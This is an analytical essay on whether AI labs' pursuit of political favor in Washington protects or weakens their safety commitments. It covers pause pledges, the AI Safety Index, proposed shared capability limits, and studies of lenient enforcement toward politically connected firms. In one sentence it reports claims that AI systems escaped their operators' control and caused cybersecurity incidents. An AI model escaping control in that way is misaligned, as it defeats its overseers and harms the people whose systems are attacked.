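Former officials know whom to call in government and what will annoy them, but they can also change the lab they join. Ball said he would work on OpenAI's internal governance as well as its policy positions, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He often criticizes both the industry and the government, so he is not simply a flatterer. OpenAI says Driscoll's duties include helping its teams understand what national security institutions need. That could help the lab explain its restrictions to the military, but it could also help the military argue for removing them.

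Former Army Secretary Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quoted a professor at American University who saw a possible conflict of interest. An official who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to anger it. That official may leave the lab's safeguards alone, but may also overlook its broken promises.

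Labs also prepare for other administrations. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks moves between government and business, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials at AI companies. These contacts could protect a lab after a change of president, although hiring them had already irritated Trump's people.

Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its global affairs chief to improve its relations with governments. To take the job, he left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He had been one of the trust's four members, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

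### Did access change Trump's mind?

The best evidence that favor-seeking protected safety commitments comes from the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Trump also called such concerns a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that the country would lose its lead over China if it slowed down.

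On September 28 Amodei dined privately with Trump at the White House. The next day Trump hosted a lunch for Amodei, Altman, Brockman and other technology leaders. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and the chief executives had signed a "morally binding" document on self-regulation, apparently the accord in which they promised to accept independent audits. He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already regulated the industry.

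On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

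Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, then set up a task force, and later said that someone had to manage the danger. People who believe that labs' access to him helps safety can point out that this change came soon after he heard from people who build the technology.

His views on regulation changed much less. The day after dining with Amodei, he was still praising self-regulation, and seven weeks later he still opposed robust rules. His remark about guardrails included a condition that opponents could use against almost any rule, because almost any rule might slow American companies relative to China's.

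Other pressures could also explain the change in tone. Critics from both parties were attacking AI companies and their data centers, and the midterm elections were on November 3, so Trump had a reason to sound less dismissive of voters' fears. 财联社 reported that AI systems had escaped their operators' control and caused a series of cybersecurity incidents. On September 25, three days before the dinner, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and that win may have made it easier for Trump to be gracious.

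Some of his officials had also worried about AI since the spring, well before the September dinner. There was turnover among his advisers too. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes a gap left by Susie Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months as chief of staff.

The sequence of public events is not enough to separate the effect of one dinner from that of an election campaign. Showing that access mattered would require either an account from someone who was in the room of what changed Trump's mind, or a specific proposal that appeared in a lab's briefing before it appeared in an order.

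The labs faced no new federal safety duties afterward. Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A "morally binding" document leaves *p*, the chance that someone punishes a breach, close to zero. A company that breaks it risks only harming its reputation and angering the president.

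### Access for the other side

Opponents of safety rules had access to Trump too. The lunch guests included Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, outspent every other technology company on lobbying. Sacks had also advised the president from inside the White House for more than a year, so he had far more time with officials than Amodei could get at one dinner. AI companies and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), though they did not all want the same policies.

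Opponents of safety rules have gained more from their access. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. In May 2026, calls to the White House stopped an order on AI oversight. Supporters got an unenforceable accord and a task force from the autumn meetings.

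Opponents of safety regulation have an easier request to make than its supporters. They want the executive to do nothing, or to attack rules made by others, and a president can do either without Congress. Supporters want a legal duty that will outlast the administration, which needs votes that a president's goodwill can't guarantee. But a lab that asks officials only to leave its own safeguards alone is also asking them to do nothing, so political favor is more likely to protect a restriction the lab already has than to produce a law that binds its rivals.

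## The case that competition matters more than political favor

On February 24, 2026, in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. Within a week, it had also lost its defense work for refusing to give up a different safety commitment. The dispute had nothing to do with when Anthropic should stop training a model. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because other labs might not pause with it.

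On this third view, a lab's standing in Washington matters less than what its rivals do. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that adequate safeguards will take four more months. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, customers switch, and the rival can spend the added revenue on more computing power. The longer the lab waits, the more it loses, whether or not its chief executive is on good terms with the president.

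With the invented numbers in the first section's inequality, a lab facing an indifferent executive keeps its promise as long as *G*, the gain from breaking it, is no more than 120. Once *G* passed 180, the lab would break the promise even if punishment were certain, so if rivals push *G* that high, goodwill in Washington won't make the lab keep it.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the 2024 version of the promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented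 adequate safeguards".

The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
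- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a lab is most tempted to rush. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either situation exists.

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. A lab can nearly always make this argument, like the one for keeping a government contract, by pointing to a rival it considers less careful. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

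In a post accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The second was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. On this point, Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

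The company emphasized competition more when it spoke to reporters. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Schelling argued that a promise gains its force from that kind of constraint.

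These are the company's own explanations, and a company would rather blame its rivals than its own pursuit of revenue. Still, Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before it fell out with the Trump administration. In October 2024, while Biden was president, it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, so they don't prove competitive pressure, but they are hard to attribute to Trump's favor or hostility.

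In 2026, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports on its most capable models. Outsiders get more information about the risks, but the company has fewer rules that would make it stop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. By May 26, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

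### The AI Safety Index

Other labs weakened similar promises. The fullest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas:

- how companies assess risks
- the harm their products already do
- their safety frameworks
- their preparation for AI that might escape human control
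- governance
- openness

The institute collected evidence up to June 3, mainly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. They judged companies against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area and then averaged the areas.

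Anthropic came first with a C+, the highest grade any company has received in the last two editions. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The table below lists the other grades.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, one lab's broken promise can raise *G* for its rivals, because they now have to compete with a lab that has allowed itself to keep going.

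The Future of Life Institute (2026) says the index is meant to offset competitive pressure with reputational pressure, which would raise *R*. It doesn't seem to have preserved the promises to pause. The grades also aren't a good measure of whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all improved too. The indicators changed between the two editions, but a lab can clearly earn enough credit for testing and openness to make up for a weaker promise.

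The institute can't verify what companies tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalizes models that anyone can download and modify. These objections cast more doubt on the grades than on the finding about pause promises, which readers can check by comparing old and new frameworks.

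### Five labs compared

| Lab | Political posture | Main change to its commitments since 2025 | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In open conflict with the Pentagon, despite efforts to repair relations | Dropped its unilateral promise to pause (February 2026) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Friendly; its president and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC | Allowed itself to adjust requirements in response to rivals (April 2025) | C (2.28) |
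| Google DeepMind | Cooperative; its parent company lobbies heavily and seeks defense work | Effectively voided its pause commitments (by June 2026) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Friendly; the biggest lobbying spender in technology | Weakened its pause commitments (by June 2026) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Its founder gave $5 million to Trump's super PAC; seeks military work | Failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time (spring 2026) | F (0.65) |

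"By June 2026" means that the change came before the index's evidence ended on June 3.

If seeking political favor erodes safety commitments, the friendliest labs should have weakened theirs most, and Anthropic should have kept its commitments longest. If favor protects commitments, Anthropic should have weakened its own while its better-connected rivals kept theirs. If competition matters most, labs with different political relationships should have weakened their commitments in similar ways and cited one another as the reason.

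The competition view fits the evidence best. Four labs with different relationships to the White House weakened the same kind of promise, and the two at the top of the index refer to their competitors in the new terms. OpenAI loosened its framework five months before the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., so it did not need the favor bought by that gift to make the change. The timing doesn't rule out politics, because Altman was already courting Trump when OpenAI made the change.

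The grades seem to favor the erosion view, because the lab in open conflict scored highest and a lab whose founder donated to Trump scored lowest. But Anthropic also ranked first in July 2025, before its worst trouble with the administration. A company that cares more about safety may both score higher and annoy officials more often, without either causing the other. Anthropic has angered others besides the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves.

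Five labs can support few firm conclusions. Only Anthropic was in open conflict with the government, so any conclusion about the effect of conflict depends on one case. All five also faced the same president, and the table would look much the same whether the labs relaxed their commitments because of his hostility to regulation or because of competition with one another. Labs in other countries could help separate the two explanations, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety frameworks to weaken.

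### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

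The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the signers the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The center's first charge was that Anthropic warns about AI that builds better versions of itself while advertising that prospect to investors. It also accused the company of dropping its pause commitments and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

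Anthropic announced the February change in a public post and gave its reasons, so it is unfair to say it made the change "quietly". The post also contains its clearest answer to the charge about the pause, which is that a lab that stops alone may leave the field to worse ones. On lobbying, critics had attacked a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports the reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and thought Anthropic was too ready to accept a weak compromise.

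In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who signed the statement and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't sure whether a careful lab can justify building dangerous technology on the grounds that others will race anyway. But he argues that anyone who relies on this defense has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. A lab that blames competition for a broken promise should therefore work hard for rules that would restrain its competitors and itself.

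### Limits that depend on rivals

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that "every frontier lab should be willing" to commit to the same (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

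They argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each lab would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI also said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If so, a lab can pause alone despite competition, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

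OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain value.

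On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss misses much of what makes them capable. If the limit were a perplexity of 5, for example, a lab could stop at 5.1 and then make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but he writes that a complete system for pacing AI would need to offset the drawbacks of using it as a limit.

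OpenAI also left the limit undecided. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Even with a good measure, each lab would have to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. Suppose no authority enforces it, so a lab that cheats loses only its reputation, worth 60 in the earlier inequality, and gains 20 a month until its rivals notice and start racing again. If they notice after two months, the lab gains 40, which is less than it loses, but if they take six months, it gains 120 and cheating is worthwhile. Faster detection therefore makes the promise more credible, even if the labs are no more honest than before.

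Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators in every lab could shorten the delay. But the labs' earlier calls for a pause had the same problem as an unverified agreement. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all supported a pause only if others stopped too, including companies in China, and none promised to go first. A legal limit would solve part of that problem within one country, and Amodei's latest essay proposes one, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

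### Who shapes the race

The main objection to treating competition as a separate explanation is that the executive branch can change the competition between labs. Officials choose who gets contracts, and in 2026 they also decided when some models could be released. If courting the president wins a lab an opening like the one OpenAI got when the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, favor changes both *G* and the threat of punishment.

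Contracts can also draw labs into work they once avoided. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses, according to the institute's index. In February 2026 Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a contest the Pentagon had created to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, ArcaMax reported. Musk had once argued against making "new tools for killing people". OpenAI was also supporting a submission.

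Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said of the labs in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." On his account, the labs used their political influence for years to stall regulation that would have bound them all, and the race followed. But Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and still dropped its pause commitment, so a lab that backs some regulation can also give in to competitive pressure.

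People who think competition matters more can accept that the president shapes the AI race and still doubt that a lab's standing with him matters much. A policy of beating China at AI pushes every American lab to hurry, including those he dislikes. Chinese labs don't need his permission to release a model, so his goodwill toward an American lab can't stop them from catching up. A favor to one lab, such as a contract or an early release, also gives its rivals another reason to rush. If a safety promise puts a lab at a disadvantage, the president could make it easier to keep by holding competitors to the same rule, and that would help whether or not he liked the lab.

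## Whether politically connected firms face weaker safety enforcement

A rule that covers every AI lab restrains them equally only if officials will enforce it against the labs they like. If officials are lenient with those labs, *p*, the chance that someone punishes a broken promise, falls. People who think political favor protects safety commitments can accept some leniency, because a lab that wants to keep its safeguards doesn't need the threat of a fine to do so.

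There are too few AI labs, and too few binding rules governing them, to test directly whether politically connected labs face weaker safety enforcement. But economists and political scientists have tested this in industries where regulators have inspected and fined companies for decades.

Researchers can't measure the effect of political connections just by comparing companies that donate with companies that don't. Large companies donate and lobby more than small ones, and they also have more plants and better lawyers. If they pay smaller penalties for the same offense, their lawyers may be the reason.

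### Inspections of nuclear plants

*Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) compared the political spending of American power companies with government inspections of their 63 nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored the larger donors less, even though they complied less with the rules than the smaller donors did.

In their explanation, a company can get weaker enforcement without anyone asking for a favor. An inspector who orders an expensive repair knows that the company may fight the order, perhaps by complaining to members of Congress, who control the commission's budget. The inspector can't tell in advance which companies would fight, but political spending is a clue that a company is ready to take its disputes to politicians. So the inspector focuses on companies that seem less likely to fight, and the politically active company, expecting this, takes less care.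 If AI regulators reasoned the same way, a large donation could protect a lab even if the White House never mentioned the lab to them.

The finding is a correlation within one industry. Companies with old or troublesome plants might both break more rules and spend more on politics. But that would not explain why the commission watched these companies less, since a regulator with no political worries should inspect troublesome plants more often.

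Gordon and Hafer studied a commission that Congress set up to be independent of the president. Experts have since told CNN that staff cuts and Trump's executive orders are undoing that independence. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the commission, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which followed years of collusion between the government and a utility whose "self-inspections" overlooked safety problems. AI labs also mostly judge their own compliance.

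### Deaths at connected Chinese companies

Regulators might inspect politically connected companies less because those companies are safer, and counting deaths is one way to check. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top managers had been at least a vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a provincial or national post of similar rank.

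Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 workers, that would mean a death every 14 months rather than every four years. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, but after adjusting for size, ownership, industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang still found about three times as many deaths at connected companies. When they looked only at companies that had gained or lost a connected manager during those years, they estimated that the same company's death rate was more than twice as high while it employed one.

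The managers' influence seems to have worked by keeping inspectors away. Companies didn't have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major ones. This table covers the companies whose connections changed:

| | Reported violation in a year without deaths | Reported violation in a year with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0% | 16.0% |
| Unconnected | 4.6% | 15.8% |

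In years without deaths, connected companies had no reported major violations. Once a worker had died, connected companies fared no better than the rest. The gap in years without deaths is uncertain because reported violations were rare. If connections made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 11 percent of the time. The evidence on pollution is stronger. In the same group of companies, officials fined 17 percent of unconnected companies in a typical year and 7 percent of connected ones.

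Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a model of a regulator deciding whether to audit a company. Let *h* be the chance that a company that skips safety measures has a fatal accident in a given period, and let *D* be the harm an accident would do to the regulator's career. The model has two periods, and an accident in the first makes the company careful in the second. The chance of an accident at a careless company is therefore *h* + (1 − *h*)*h*, and an audit is worth the trouble if it costs the regulator less than

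h(2 − h)D

As an invented example, suppose *h* is 0.1 and *D* is 100, so that the limit is 19. Auditing an ordinary company places a burden of 10 on the regulator, so the regulator audits it. Auditing a company run by a former vice-mayor places a burden of 30, because he has friends who can make trouble, so the regulator doesn't audit it. If a new law makes an accident twice as damaging to the regulator's career, the limit rises to 38, and the connected company is worth auditing too.

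Many Chinese provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" laws, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed safety targets. In provinces that passed one during the study period, the death rate fell by 86 percent at politically connected companies and by 30 percent at the others. Deaths were falling across the whole sample, so the difference between the two figures matters more than either alone. The provinces also chose whether and when to pass these laws, which is why Fisman and Wang call this result suggestive.

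In provinces with these laws, connected companies also became about 15 percentage points less likely than others to pay pollution fines, while elsewhere there was almost no difference. Fisman and Wang suspect that the companies stopped using their influence to avoid safety rules and used it to avoid environmental ones instead. If a government stopped favored AI labs from avoiding one set of rules, the labs might similarly use their influence to avoid another.

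Within 30 trading days of a fatal accident, shares in connected companies fell 8 or 9 percent relative to shares in unconnected ones. This is evidence against the explanation that companies hired former officials because they expected accidents and wanted help with the consequences, since investors should then have worried less about connected companies after an accident. Companies may also have hidden deaths, but connected ones were probably better at hiding them, which would make the true gap in deaths larger than the measured one. Fisman and Wang still warn against strong causal claims, because the connected managers were not randomly assigned to companies.

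### Close elections and clean air

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses close congressional elections, which can approximate random assignment, to study enforcement of the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the act, which limits pollution from factories and power plants. Two similar chemical companies might donate to candidates in different races, one of whom wins with 51 percent of the vote while the other loses with 49 percent. Bad weather or a late scandal may have decided which company gained a connection in Congress. If regulators then treat that company more leniently, the connection is the likely reason.

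The method had four steps:

1. The researchers took House and Senate races from 1980 to 2010 and kept those that the winner won by less than five percentage points, roughly the closest 8 percent.
2. For each publicly traded company, they counted the candidates in those races who had received money from its political action committee, the fund through which a company gives to candidates.
3. They divided the number of winners by the number of candidates. A company that backed five candidates, three of whom won, scored 0.6.
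4. They checked whether companies with higher scores had fewer investigations, penalties and fines in the following year.

They also adjusted for each company's finances and lasting traits, such as its industry, and for changes that affected every company in a given year. The method works only if donors couldn't predict the winners, and apparently they couldn't. Winners of these races had received about half of the contributions, whether they won by four points or by less than one.

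Companies whose candidates had won faced just as many investigations as the others. They then received fewer penalties and paid smaller fines. In simplified form, the estimate for fines was

log(1 + fines next year) = −0.139 × (share of candidates who won) + other factors

The share of winners typically differed between companies by 0.322. Multiplying the two numbers gives −0.045, which Heitz and colleagues translate into fines about 4.4 percent lower. This percentage is rough because most companies paid no fine in most years, so it combines avoiding a fine altogether with paying a smaller one. The estimate for all fines together only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the separate estimates for federal and state fines pass it easily.

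Air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants showed no clear difference in pollution, apart from weak signs of more carbon monoxide near the connected ones, so cleaner plants don't explain the leniency. The study supports only half of the argument that political favor erodes safety. Connections in Congress made punishment less likely or less severe, but the companies don't seem to have responded by polluting much more. In the nuclear and Chinese studies, companies with more political influence did behave worse.

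Companies gained more when the winning candidate they had supported was senior, held a leadership post or sat on a committee that oversaw the EPA or its budget. They also gained more when they had given the winner the legal maximum of $10,000. Ties to winning Republicans were associated with fewer penalties, while ties to winning Democrats had no measurable effect. Penalties rose for companies when a politician they had supported later lost office.

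A second test used special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant unexpectedly. Usually only one takes place at a time, so a company's luck depends on a single race. Investigations again didn't differ, and the gaps in penalties and fines were more than six times as large as in the first test. But there were only 27 close special elections in 30 years, too few to estimate the size of these gaps precisely.

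Every company in these comparisons had donated to a candidate, so the gap in penalties could have come partly from winning candidates protecting their donors and partly from those candidates pressing regulators to be harsh with companies that had backed their opponents. Either would mean that politics influenced penalties, but only protecting donors would be leniency.

### Fraud, bribery and tariffs

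Connected companies do better with financial regulators too. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors. She measured connections by long-term political contributions and lobbying. Connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did. These differences were larger when the money went to politicians who could put pressure on the SEC, or to lobbyists who had worked there. If that is also true of AI, hiring the regulator's former staff, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing with White House officials, may help a lab more than general lobbying.

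The companies Correia studied chose how much to spend on politics, so her results are weaker evidence of causation than the close-election results. But other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Political connections, tacit power and corporate misconduct* (2022) reports that connected companies were less likely to face SEC action after correcting their accounts. In accounting cases, connected companies were just as likely to settle as others, but their settlements were smaller.

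Most of the AI money that went to Trump's super PAC came from individuals, not labs, so the treatment of individual donors also matters. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2022), in *Negation of Sanctions*, found that executives who committed fraud received lighter civil and criminal sanctions if they had made political contributions.

Bribery cases show how the government treats companies after it has caught them. In *Does Political Connection Mitigate the Sanctions for Corruptions?*, Wu and Yan (2026) examined penalties under the law that forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. They used 151 cases from 1995 to 2020 and measured connections by lobbying and contributions, according to the University of Waterloo's *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery*. They measured how harsh each penalty was by dividing the fine by what the company had earned from the bribe, so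 a company that made $10 million and paid $15 million would score 1.5.

Better-connected companies paid smaller penalties relative to their gains, especially when the bribes were large. Wu and Yan found no sign that these companies had committed milder offenses or cooperated more with investigators. The government was also less likely to name the prosecutors in their cases, which makes leniency harder for outsiders to trace. After a heavy penalty, companies tended to increase their political spending.

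The main weakness is that well-connected companies can usually afford better lawyers, and most of these cases ended in negotiation. The sample also leaves out every bribe that the government never punished, which may hide some favoritism. If prosecutors dropped weak cases against well-connected companies, the remaining cases against those companies would be the worst ones and should have drawn higher penalties.

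Politics may also increase enforcement against companies without political allies. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2024) found that bribery cases against foreign companies rose by more than 21 percent before Senate elections. American companies in the same senators' states saw no similar rise, and the pre-election cases tended to be weak. *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?* (Stephenson, 2022), a legal scholar's response to an earlier draft, argued that the draft's bold conclusions did not survive scrutiny. Because of this dispute, the study is thin evidence for political targeting.

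Tariffs provide a clearer case. In Trump's first term, his administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and let companies apply for exemptions product by product. Fotak, Lee and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared companies' success with their past political giving. Companies that had given to Republicans were more likely to win exemptions, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely. The researchers couldn't observe everything that made one application stronger than another, though it is hard to see why Republican donors would write better applications than Democratic donors. Tariff exemptions have nothing to do with safety, but officials decided them one request at a time, with little review, which closely resembles how the executive branch handled AI model releases in 2026.

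### More questions for connected companies

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC Captured?*, reached a different conclusion about the SEC than Correia did. They studied an earlier stage of its work, in which staff read a company's financial reports and send it a letter with questions. Politically connected companies were more likely to receive these letters, and their reviews raised more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese, Khan and Ramanna argued that this doesn't fit the idea that connected companies control the SEC.

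Both findings can be true, because questions hurt a company far less than penalties do. An SEC official might review a connected company especially carefully and still hesitate to bring a case against it. The air pollution results partly fit this account, since connected companies faced as many investigations as others but fewer penalties.

But extra letters could also have made penalties less necessary. If staff caught a misleading statement early and the company corrected it, there would be no reason for enforcement later, and Correia's connected companies would look favored when they had only received closer attention. Her finding that they also paid lower penalties once the SEC did bring a case is harder to explain this way. The extra letters are evidence against the idea that officials simply overlook problems at connected companies. But the link between connections and letters is a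 correlation, and connected companies may have had more complicated accounts that deserved more questions.

The government's AI testing center, CAISI, might test a friendly lab's models as thoroughly as any other lab's, yet the lab might face no consequences for ignoring the results. Thorough testing alone therefore wouldn't show that the lab faces the same enforcement as others.

### Suharto and Cheney

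The value of political connections depends heavily on the country. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman measured it in Indonesia under President Suharto, who had ruled for three decades. Companies with ties to Suharto usually did well, but not necessarily because of those ties. Fisman therefore looked at days when investors heard rumors that Suharto was ill. If the ties were valuable, the share prices of companies that depended on him should have fallen more than those of other companies on those days.

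Fisman used a consultancy's five-point scale of companies' dependence on Suharto to study six episodes of rumors about his health between 1995 and 1997. The share prices of more dependent companies did worse in all six, and the gap was statistically significant in five, though only weakly in two of those. During the rumors of July 4–9, 1996, each extra point on the scale was associated with an additional loss of 0.95 percentage points, so a company at the top of the scale lost nearly four percentage points more than one at the bottom.

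Fisman used the losses during the rumors to estimate what the connection itself was worth. Investment bankers in Jakarta expected the whole market to fall by 20 percent if Suharto died, so Fisman scaled up the losses to match a fall of that size. He estimated that Suharto's favor accounted for about 23 percent of the value of the most connected companies, according to a survey paper on corruption (2012). Unlike the losses during the rumors, that figure depends on the bankers' guess.

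Fisman and colleagues later tried the same method in the United States. *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012) identified companies linked to Dick Cheney through their boards of directors. Cheney had heart trouble both as a candidate and in office, and the connected companies' shares did not react to news of his heart attacks.

Suharto could award a monopoly or a license largely on his own authority, and nobody knew who would succeed him or whether a successor would honor his arrangements. Cheney was unusually powerful for a vice president, but Congress, the courts and the agencies limited what he could give a friend, and a company that lost its connection to him could look for help elsewhere in Washington. Links between boards may also be a poor measure of who could ask him for a favor.

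The Cheney result doesn't contradict the air pollution study, because the savings in that study would be too small to affect a large company's share price. The average company in the study paid about $777,000 a year in Clean Air Act penalties and related costs, so a 4.4 percent saving is roughly $34,000.

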